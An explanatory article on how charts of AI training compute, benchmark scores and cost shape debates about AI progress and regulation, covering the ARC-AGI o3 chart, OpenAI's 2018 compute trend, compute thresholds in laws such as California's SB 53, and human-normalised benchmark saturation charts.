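# Influential but flawed charts in debates about AI risk and policy

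## How a chart turns AI data into an argument

Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence rests on a small number of charts. They plot the computation used to train AI systems, the systems' test scores beside those of people, the length of the tasks the systems can finish, or experts' estimates of the danger. Journalists, investors and legislators cite these charts as evidence of how fast the technology is moving. Several of the most influential have had real faults, such as a wrong number or a trend line extended well past its data. Critics have also blamed some charts for conclusions their makers never drew.

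A chart from December 2024 can be read in two very different ways. The ARC Prize foundation tests AI systems on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for most people and were then very hard for language models. Its chart put the share of puzzles solved on the vertical axis and the cost per puzzle on the horizontal one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5%. The company's new model, o3, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

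The other reading begins with the horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. o3's best score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 for the same work. The dots for OpenAI's earlier o1 models were lower, but also much further left. The chart didn't show o1 and o3 at the same cost, so readers couldn't tell from it how much better o3 was for the same money. The dots are consistent with a leap in ability, but also with a smaller gain combined with a leap in spending. OpenAI had also trained the tested version of o3 on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles.

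Charts matter more in this debate than in most because the AI systems that people worry about mostly do not exist yet. People arguing about road safety can look at last year's crashes, but the closest thing to evidence about future AI systems is a trend line drawn through earlier ones. Much of the data on existing systems is also private, so outsiders usually have only public benchmarks. When companies do publish internal figures, these can conflict with the public charts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared one extrapolation from public benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about their internal work. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios do not prove the benchmark wrong, because benchmark tasks differ from messy office work.

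When evidence is scarce, people focus on the little that exists. The time-horizon chart from the research organisation METR plots the length of task that AI models can complete. Writing about this chart in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) observed that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* attributed the chart's success with experts partly to a "sheen of rigor" over a story they already accepted.

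### What goes on the chart

Using a chart to argue from data involves at least seven decisions: which cases to include, what quantity to put on the vertical axis, what scale to use, what line to fit, how to show uncertainty, how far to extend the line, and what title to give the chart. Any of them can introduce problems. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 700 problematic claims from fact-checking sites, research collections and controversial websites, and found breakdowns at stages ranging from data collection to the reader's own biases.

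Choosing which systems to plot is the first step and the hardest for readers to detect, since they cannot see what was left out. OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute showed a small set of chosen systems. Many AI charts plot only record-setters, and a line of records can never go down, whatever happens to the field as a whole. The pace of releases can also distort a chart. If a company splits one large upgrade into ten small ones, it adds nine dots without adding any progress. To account for such effects when testing whether progress had sped up, the research group Epoch AI prepared the same data in four ways in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). These included record-setters only, the main numbered releases of three companies, and a version that spreads each gain over the days between releases. The paper's broad conclusions held in all four, a check that a chart with only one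 selection does not provide.

The next choice is which quantity to plot. For AI it is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that everyone's systems attempt. A score of zero seldom means complete inability, nor does a score near 100% usually mean mastery. When the best systems all score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them, which is called saturation. ARC-AGI-1, the version that o3 attempted, is saturated, and in November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5%. Scores also depend on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on that later version with software that let it carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both figures, but a chart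 with room for one bar would have to omit one of them.

A point on a test need not correspond to a fixed amount of ability. Someone who gets six answers right in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this to AI. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve upwards. The essay treats these as essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. Such a transformation preserves the ranking of models but can change whether progress looks steady or explosive. "Capabilities are accelerating" is therefore a claim about a particular measure, and anyone charting it needs to name that measure. Quantities with a natural unit, such as dollars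 or arithmetic operations, avoid this problem unless people read them as measures of ability.

### Doublings and logarithmic axes

Many AI trends are roughly exponential: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The usual summary is the doubling time, the time that steady growth takes to double the quantity. If the quantity starts at N0 and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

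N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d).

With a doubling time of 12 months, three years bring an eightfold increase. With six months they bring a factor of 64.

On an ordinary, linear axis, equal distances mean equal additions. Exponential growth then looks nearly flat for most of the chart and rises steeply at the end, whatever date the chart ends on. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances mean equal multiplications, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into log N(t) = log N0 + t/d, a straight line that rises by one doubling every d months. Both axes can mislead. The linear axis hides the early history and makes the latest rise look like a sudden break. The logarithmic axis shows whether the growth rate has changed, but it shrinks a tenfold gap to a single gridline, and a reader who misses the labels may mistake runaway growth for gradual growth.

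A logarithmic *horizontal* axis, like the cost axis in the o3 chart, has the opposite effect, making diminishing returns look like steady progress. If a model scores 50% at $10 a task, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000, the dots form a straight rising line, even though each ten-point gain multiplies the cost per task by ten.

### Fitting a line and extending it

Take five invented yearly values: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They double every 12 months. Now replace the last with 160. The logarithms to base 2 were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4; the last becomes about 7.32. The standard method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. To get its slope, multiply each logarithm by its year's distance from the middle year, add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

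(−2×0 − 1×1 + 0×2 + 1×3 + 2×7.32) / 10 ≈ 1.66 doublings a year.

A fitted slope of 1.66 doublings per year gives a doubling time of about 7.2 months, but the quantity didn't grow at that rate in any of the four years. It doubled in each of the first three and grew twentyfold in the fourth. The points at either end affect the slope most, and in AI charts the right-hand point is usually the newest and least settled.

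The shape of the fitted line is also a choice. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of its time horizons, which amounts to exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's estimates for 15 leading models and fitted an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Its turning point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve lay much closer to the raw data, but this comparison favours it because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the raw values, where the few largest dominate, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and write that data alone cannot rule out either curve. Epoch AI tried eight curves and judged them by how well they predicted later results that were not used to fit them. Three of its four measures showed faster progress than a single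 straight trend would give, but several curves did about equally well, and Epoch declined to name a precise growth rate. There may be too few data points. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr counts about 20 effective points in METR's series, not enough to tell a break in the trend from noise.

A chart can show how uncertain an estimate is by including a range called a confidence interval. For the altered series, the textbook 95% interval for the doubling time runs from about 4 to 27 months, which includes the original 12. For the unaltered series, the same formula gives an interval of zero width because the five points lie exactly on a line. The real uncertainty is greater than zero, but the formula models only the scatter of points around the line. The interval would stay just as narrow if the benchmark were unrepresentative or all five measurements were off by the same factor.

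The o3 chart shows how large the unmodelled part can be. ARC Prize had no official price for o3, so it used the prices of other models. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* recounts that ARC Prize first estimated the cost of o3's best run at around $3,000 a task. The estimate rose to perhaps $30,000 in early 2025 and is now $4,560, although the run itself had not changed. One row of the published table still seems to use an old price. It lists $66,772 for o3's cheaper run on 400 public puzzles, which works out at about $600 per million tokens (the units of text by which companies charge), while the other rows use $80. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded $6,677 for that run when the results came out.

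Extending a line magnifies any error in fitting it. Five years after the last invented value, the 12-month trend reaches 512 and the 7.2-month trend reaches about 20,400, so changing one point by a factor of ten changes the forecast by a factor of 40.

People who extend trends sometimes expect them to continue too long and sometimes expect them to level off too soon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the first error the "trillion pound baby fallacy", because a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling it until college. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects examples of the second. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates steadying, and year after year energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to stall. The list ranks an S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues first because the next model released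 broke away from it. They had offered the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, and its failure supported their point.

Extrapolation is most reliable when the forecaster understands what drives the trend, as with an epidemic whose rate of spread and susceptible population are known. When that understanding is missing, Astral Codex Ten falls back on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. For AI progress since 2019, this gives seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The rule contains no information about AI and is useful mainly for challenging anyone who is sure that the trend will bend next year or that it never will.

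The caption is chosen last, and it can override all the earlier decisions. In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a chart with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Its blue bars grew from July 2023 to July 2026, but it had no vertical axis. Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, could not tell whether the bars stood for spending, data centres or a benchmark. Most flawed captions are less obvious. They name something broader than the axis measures, such as "AI capabilities" above a chart of puzzles solved.

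### Errors, framing choices and misreadings

These faults are of different kinds, and the invented series can illustrate each. The first is an *error*, a wrong number or drawing. If someone typed 160 when the true last value was 16, the remedy would be to correct the number.

Suppose instead that 160 is accurate but belongs to an experimental system that nobody could afford to use. It should appear in a chart of records but not in a chart of products. Including it is a *framing choice*, a defensible decision that affects the conclusion. Here it shortens the doubling time from 12 months to 7.2. Every chart contains such choices. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026) describes an established classification of them, which covers what data a chart includes, how values become positions and colours, how labels are worded, and what information is given about sources. Readers can fairly ask the maker to state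 the choice and, where it matters, show the result of the alternative.

Finally, a reader might see an accurate, clearly labelled chart of training compute and conclude that AI becomes twice as intelligent every year. This is a *misreading*, an inference the chart does not support. The maker may have done nothing wrong, although a better caption might have helped. Misreadings deserve at least as much attention as bad drawing. *ChartCheck* (2023) cites Lisnic and colleagues, who studied Twitter posts and found that people mislead with charts most often through faulty arguments about them, such as picking convenient dates, and less often through deceptive design.

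None of the three settles whether the conclusion is true. ARC Prize's cost estimates for o3 varied by a factor of about ten, and its caption claimed more than the data supported. But ARC Prize also predicted in 2024 that costs would drop quickly and that such models would compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same benchmark for around $12 a task, as *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 on its lowest setting reached 88.0% for $0.67, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Sceptics were right that the original score had been enormously expensive, but anyone who concluded that it would stay unaffordable for many years was wrong.

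## Choosing which systems to plot: charts of training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A chart of compute avoids the scoring problems of a benchmark, but its maker still has to decide which systems to include. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. OpenAI thought it "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities". Greg Brockman, then the company's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence might be near.

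### How OpenAI built the chart

The chart begins with AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems that DeepMind published in late 2017. Fifteen systems are labeled. OpenAI chose results that were "relatively well known", had "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough information to estimate that compute.

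OpenAI had two ways of estimating, and AlexNet shows both. One is to count the operations in the training run:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image × 2 × 3.

The factor of 2 counts a multiply-add as two operations. The factor of 3 accounts for the backward pass, which is used to adjust the network and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. OpenAI put the result at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, a unit of roughly 10^20 operations. The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's creators had used two graphics chips for five to six days, and OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. This gave a similar result, 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

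OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, and in most cases it checked them with the researchers who had built the system. An error of that size would barely change the trend. The chart shows a 300,000-fold rise over roughly 62 months, which is about 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate were three times too high, there would be 16.6 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

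The choice of which systems to include matters more. OpenAI left important results that needed little compute out of the trend and listed them in an appendix. One is "Attention Is All You Need", the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. Training its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than VGG, a 2014 image classifier that is on the chart. AlphaGo Zero, published four months after the transformer, used roughly 20,000 times as much. The transformer would have been far below the trend line on a chart of the decade's most influential work.

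OpenAI's defence is that the chart describes the largest runs and that these results "aren't material" to it. That is fair, since leaving them out was a framing choice that OpenAI disclosed, and anyone who took the line to show the compute that progress in AI requires was misreading it. But OpenAI didn't apply the rule evenly. The chart includes DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times less than AlexNet the year before. That doesn't seem like a lot of compute for its time, and such a low point so early in the series makes the fitted line steeper.

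### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The opening paragraph of the post has been revised. An earlier version, copied by the research group AI Impacts, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 18 months under Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval). In that version, growth at the Moore's law rate would have produced only a 12-fold increase. The later version gives these figures as 3.4 months, two years and 7-fold.

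The later page is still dated 16 May 2018 and has no correction note, so the exact date of the change is unclear. People were still quoting 3.5 months in early 2019. In November 2019, OpenAI added a section on systems from 1959 to 2012, which uses the 3.4-month and two-year figures throughout, and the opening may have changed at the same time.

The data behind the trend don't seem to have changed at all. According to AI Impacts, the original caption already gave the doubling time as 3.43 months, so the opening paragraph had simply rounded it badly. That was an error, if a small one. Small differences in a doubling time do add up, as the growth over 62 months shows:

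| Doubling time | Growth over 62 months |
|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 310,000-fold |
| 3.5 months | about 215,000-fold |
| 6 months | about 1,300-fold |
| 18 months | about 11-fold |
| 24 months | about 6-fold |

OpenAI's own comparison figures, 12 and 7, are a little higher than the last two rows because they fit a slightly longer period.

Changing the doubling time for Moore's law from 18 months to two years was a framing choice, since both figures were in common use. The change made AI look more exceptional. In the early wording, AI compute had grown 25,000 times as much as Moore's law would have given, and in the later wording about 43,000 times as much. A reader who had seen only one version could not have known that the contrast depended on the choice of doubling time.

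### The same growth as bad news

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought most people were drawing the wrong lesson from the chart. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, he pointed out that the data could just as easily support pessimism.

People could already see what the AI systems of 2018 could do, but the chart showed that these systems had used far more compute than people had assumed. An 18-month doubling time would have given about 3.4 doublings in 62 months, whereas OpenAI found about 18. If the same visible progress took five times as many doublings, each doubling had produced only about a fifth as much progress as people had thought.

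Garfinkel added that they had also been overestimating how long the growth could last. OpenAI's own figures support this. It believed the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and it put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year, which it took as a sign that "absolute limits remain far away". But it also said compute was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, spending would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years if chips got no cheaper. Cheaper chips would delay this only slightly, because most of the growth came from using more chips. Ryan Carey, whose work Garfinkel cites, expected the trend to run into physical and financial limits within the decade.

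So if compute was a main driver of progress, as OpenAI had argued, progress should soon slow, and people should expect to be "underwhelmed" by how far AI had got by then. Garfinkel noted that researchers in other fields usually see fast-growing inputs as a reason for pessimism about progress. Drug companies, for example, spend exponentially more on research while the flow of new drugs stays steady, and the industry doesn't regard that as encouraging.

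One reply was that Garfinkel's argument requires a good measure of what AI systems can do. If compute turns out to be much higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse or the systems are better than people thought. Garfinkel in effect chose the first explanation, but nobody in 2018 could measure an AI system's general ability precisely enough to rule out the second.

Another reply is that growth will end, but if AI can match the human brain at some amount of compute, a short burst of growth could be enough to get there. This argument needs a believable estimate of that amount, a reason to think growth will reach it before the money runs out, and a reason to think having the compute would be nearly enough to build the system. Garfinkel had anticipated the argument and doubted that anyone could make all three convincing. Even if someone did, the chart would mostly affect estimates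 of when the threshold will be reached, and would provide little evidence about whether it exists.

### More systems and more years

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published a larger analysis, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, with estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. They found a doubling time of about six months for the period since 2010, which seems to contradict OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months. Over 62 months, the two rates differ by a factor of more than 200 in total growth, as the table above shows.

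But the two analyses cover different years. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they got nearly the same answer as OpenAI:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |

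An analysis of twice as many systems from the same years reproduced OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time, so any flaw in that figure was not a calculation error.

The table shows slower growth over the whole period than in either half because the lines fitted to the two halves don't meet. The first line ends at about 10^21 operations, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. This drop makes a single line fitted to all the data less steep than either.

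Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the data showed either a single trend that slowed or a separate group of very large systems that appeared around 2015 and grew at its own rate. They preferred the second reading, partly because a few companies had started spending far more than everyone else. On that reading, training compute doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary systems from 2012 to 2022, and every 10.7 months for the very large ones, which started from a much higher level. The single-trend reading is also reasonable, since the large group contained only 19 systems.

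AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero attracted particular suspicion. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year. OpenAI had not plotted AlphaGo Master, but AlphaGo Zero is at the right-hand end of its chart, where it strongly affects the slope. When Sevilla and colleagues removed both from their regression on all systems, the central estimate of the slope stayed the same, though the data became much less noisy. When they removed both from the regression on record-setters alone, the line fitted much better and the upper end of the range for the slope changed greatly. The two systems therefore have a large effect on the trend in a chart of records, which is close to what OpenAI had drawn, but very little effect on the trend in a chart of many systems.

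Including AlphaGo Zero in the chart mainly distorted its forecast of future growth. AlphaGo Zero remained the largest known training run for almost four years. By October 2021 the largest was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model trained with about four times as much compute. Had compute kept doubling every 3.4 months over those 48 months, the largest run would have used about 18,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov analyzed the largest runs between 2018 and 2020 and estimated a doubling time of more than two years, about the pace of Moore's law.

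OpenAI had warned that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, and had also written that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". That caution about confidence is still defensible, but it encouraged readers to expect the trend to continue, when the growth in records had already stalled by the time the post came out.

Garfinkel and Carey were therefore right that the growth couldn't last. But the disappointment Garfinkel expected didn't follow, and AI systems in 2026 can do far more than those of 2018. Both sides had treated compute as one of the main drivers of progress. OpenAI had also named algorithms and data, but its chart didn't measure them. The transformer, an advance in algorithms, was listed in the appendix.

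### Estimating what companies keep secret

In 2018 OpenAI could ask researchers whether its numbers were right. Leading companies now keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes. Many recent points on public charts are therefore outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI, which several of Sevilla's co-authors helped to found, maintains the best-known collection of such estimates.

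On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. The figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the initial run. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said these included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some models had used considerably less.

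Anthropic said "most" and did not give figures for individual models, so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of such figures, thought the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. But Nesov lowered an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

The revision shows how such estimates work. The usual rule of thumb for a language model is

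training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where active parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model uses for each token of text. The 6 is the same 2 × 3 that OpenAI used for AlexNet. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10^26 operations. The revised guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^25. The estimate fell by a factor of four.

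Outsiders could not observe any of these inputs. Nesov had estimated the model's size partly from what Anthropic charges to run it, using assumptions about the company's profit margin and the share of its chips' capacity it uses. Nesov had assumed that share was 60% to 70% and now guessed about 40%. Each assumption was reasonable, but errors in model size have a large effect on the compute estimate. When the number of tokens is a multiple of the number of parameters, doubling the parameters quadruples the compute. Nesov's new estimate was adjusted to fit one more fact, but it is still a guess.

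How much estimation errors distort a chart depends on which points they affect. If every estimate is four times too high, correcting them moves the whole line down but leaves the doubling time the same. If only the recent estimates are too high, the slope is wrong as well. For example, a chart on which compute doubles every six months for six years shows 12 doublings. If its last point is four times too high, there were only 10, and the true doubling time is 7.2 months. The second case seems more likely for AI, since developers used to publish training details and now mostly don't.

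Confidence intervals on these charts may not account for a shared error in the compute estimates for existing models. Epoch AI has forecast how many models will exceed various amounts of compute, with 80% intervals that allow for a different kind of uncertainty, about chip prices, the length of training runs and how companies divide compute among models. The same issue affects policy charts. A report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected training compute to the 2040s and marked levels such as "1,000 × GPT-4" and "1 million × GPT-4". The chart labels its figure for GPT-4 as an estimate. If that estimate is off by some factor, every marked level is off by the same factor.

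Epoch AI does not appear to have replied to Anthropic's disclosure, or revised its charts, in the first days afterwards. A revision would be difficult because the disclosure put most models under 10^26 without naming them or giving a value to plot for any of them. A chart could now distinguish disclosed figures from inferred ones, and show a wide range for the inferred ones.

The disclosure also doesn't mean that AI companies need less compute overall. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. Companies also use this compute for experiments and for running models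 for customers. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute", so a chart of either is poor evidence about the other.

### Laws that count operations

Several governments use compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. In January 2025, the United States used a threshold of 10^26 in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that it later withdrew. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites both thresholds and forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's by the end of 2028.

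California's SB 53 sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*), so a badly placed threshold could spread.

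Errors in public estimates can distort the decision about where to set the threshold, but they do not directly change who is covered, because a developer knows how much compute it used. A legislator who saw a public chart with the leading Claude models above 10^26 would have expected SB 53 to cover them, and would have been wrong about most of the 2026 models. The law can still apply to Anthropic as a company if one of its models exceeds the threshold, but important duties, including incident reporting, concern the models that exceed it. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

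Legislators had made the threshold harder for officials to change. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late changes to SB 53 addressed opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Supporters of a fixed threshold can say that it gives companies certainty, but it stays the same while training methods improve.

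Such improvement creates reasons both to raise a fixed threshold and to lower it. As companies buy more chips, more models cross the threshold, including many that are no longer close to the best. Epoch AI therefore argued that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. As algorithms get better, a given level of ability needs fewer operations, so capable models can fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Before 2026, the growing number of models above the threshold got most of the attention, but Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that capable models falling below it were the more urgent problem for SB 53. CNAS had estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, although part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the number of operations.

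Anthropic called a training-compute threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as self-serving. AB 1, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, within days of the disclosure, would lower the threshold to 10^25 and add outside evaluators and stronger enforcement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

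A threshold of 10^25 operations would match the EU's figure and include more of the Claude models, but it would soon become outdated. If algorithms alone became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^25 in about two years.

Compute still has advantages as a legal test despite these flaws. A developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is a single number that a regulator can check against records of chips and electricity. Epoch AI still considers it a useful proxy for capability, and that broad pattern across models holds even if the figures for some of them are off by a factor of four. The differences that matter to a threshold are often factors of a thousand. A model trained with 10^22 operations is very unlikely to rival one trained with 10^26 in the same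 year.

The best case for compute thresholds also gives them a limited role. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to pick out models that might be risky, then examine those models more closely through notification, testing and risk assessment. The test results would help determine what a developer has to do. On this view, some false alarms are acceptable because harmless models will pass the later checks, but missing a risky model is a serious failure because nobody then checks it. That favours a low threshold combined with a second criterion for closer examination, such as test results or a developer's size. McCandlish took a similar position, calling compute an important foundation of AI research while urging regulators to look also at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

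Monitoring compute may be a less dependable way to enforce an international agreement. Some proposals would let researchers share new algorithms openly, assuming inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. After the disclosure, backslashN worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be sufficient, if they weren't already. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If a model like Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. Both the 3 × 10^26 figure and the efficiency gain are outsiders' guesses.

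## Setting human performance at zero: benchmark saturation charts

Benchmark scores, unlike training compute, have no common unit, so a score of 90% on handwritten digits is not directly comparable to 90% on graduate-level physics. Putting several benchmarks on one chart therefore requires rescaling them, and the best-known method measures each score by its distance from a human one. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) sets human performance at zero and each benchmark's first AI result at −1. The lines on its chart rise from −1 towards zero and past it, much faster for newer benchmarks than for older ones.

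### A chart drawn to criticise benchmarks

Kiela and colleagues wanted to show that fixed benchmarks were failing. The creators of GLUE, a collection of language tests, had thought the methods of the day could not solve it, but AI systems caught up with its human baseline within a year. Yet the same kinds of system failed on simple examples. Adding one sentence to a passage could make a question-answering model give a wrong answer. Models that scored over 90% on two standard tests of whether one statement follows from another could not get past 50% on the later rounds of a similar test, which people had written to make models fail. Kiela and colleagues concluded that standard evaluations "overstate the ability of our models". Their remedy was Dynabench, a website where people would keep writing questions that the current models got wrong but other people got right.

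The figure spread more widely than the argument it accompanied. In 2023 Kiela and three co-authors published an update, *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of the company Contextual AI. They observed, without objecting, that scientists and publications, including *Science* the year before, had used the figure as a quick way to show AI progress accelerating. They called the old plot "hopelessly outdated", added newer language benchmarks and repeated their complaint about static tests. They also noted that after GPT-3, researchers had begun testing models with few or no worked examples, whereas earlier they had usually trained a model on each benchmark's own data. This change made the newer curves slightly less steep, and it means the old and new lines on the combined chart don't measure quite the same thing.

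Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics for general readers, then made an interactive version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. It moved the first score from −1 to −100, which is only a change of scale. It also made a significant change by replacing the benchmarks' names with names of abilities. GLUE became "Language understanding" and its harder successor SuperGLUE became "Nuanced language interpretation". HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described scene continues, became "Predictive reasoning".

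The new labels help readers who have never heard of HellaSwag, and Our World in Data explains each of them in its notes. The title also says "test scores". But a line called "Reading comprehension" that rises above zero looks like a finding about reading in general. The line shows results on SQuAD 1.1, where a system has to pick out the part of a given paragraph that answers a question. Kiela and colleagues had written that they didn't consider this format representative even of answering questions about a supplied text. The relabelling was a framing choice that turned a chart about saturated tests into one about AI overtaking people. The data still ended in 2023 when Our World in Data archived the page in November 2026.

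### What the rescaling does

The position of a score on the chart is

(score − human) / (human − first AI score).

For each benchmark, Contextual AI took the first AI score from the paper that introduced it, using the best system the benchmark's creators had tried. It then set that score to −1 and human performance to 0.

Suppose the first system scored 80 and a later model scores 92. With a human baseline of 90, the chart plots the later model at (92 − 90) / (90 − 80) = +0.2, above human performance. With a baseline of 95, it plots the same score at (92 − 95) / (95 − 80) = −0.2, below human performance.

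Human baselines can differ by much more than five points depending on who takes the test. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, they gave 20 of the problems to a few university students. One who disliked mathematics solved eight, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Either score, 40% or 90%, could be used as a "human baseline", though each is one person's result on 20 questions.

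The first AI score affects the shape of a line but not when it crosses zero. In the following example, the human baseline is 90, and the best models score 85 after one year and 92 after two. The cases differ only in the score of the benchmark creators' first system.

| | First system scores 80 | First system scores 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | −1 | −1 |
| After one year (85) | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| After two years (92) | +0.20 | +0.07 |

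With the stronger first system, the line rises by 0.5 in the first year and 0.7 in the second, which looks like acceleration. With the weaker one, it rises by 0.83 and then 0.23, which looks like a slowdown. A one-point gain on the test also moves the line three times as far when the first system is the stronger one. If a benchmark's creators put little effort into their first system, the chart will therefore show rapid early progress.

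Comparing the steepness of the benchmarks' lines has the same weakness, because every line starts at −1 no matter how far the first system was from human performance. A system could reach human performance soon after a benchmark's launch because AI was improving faster, because more researchers were working on the problem, or because the first system was already close. Kiela and colleagues credited greater computing power and better algorithms, and both did improve enormously, but the figure alone cannot separate those causes from the others.

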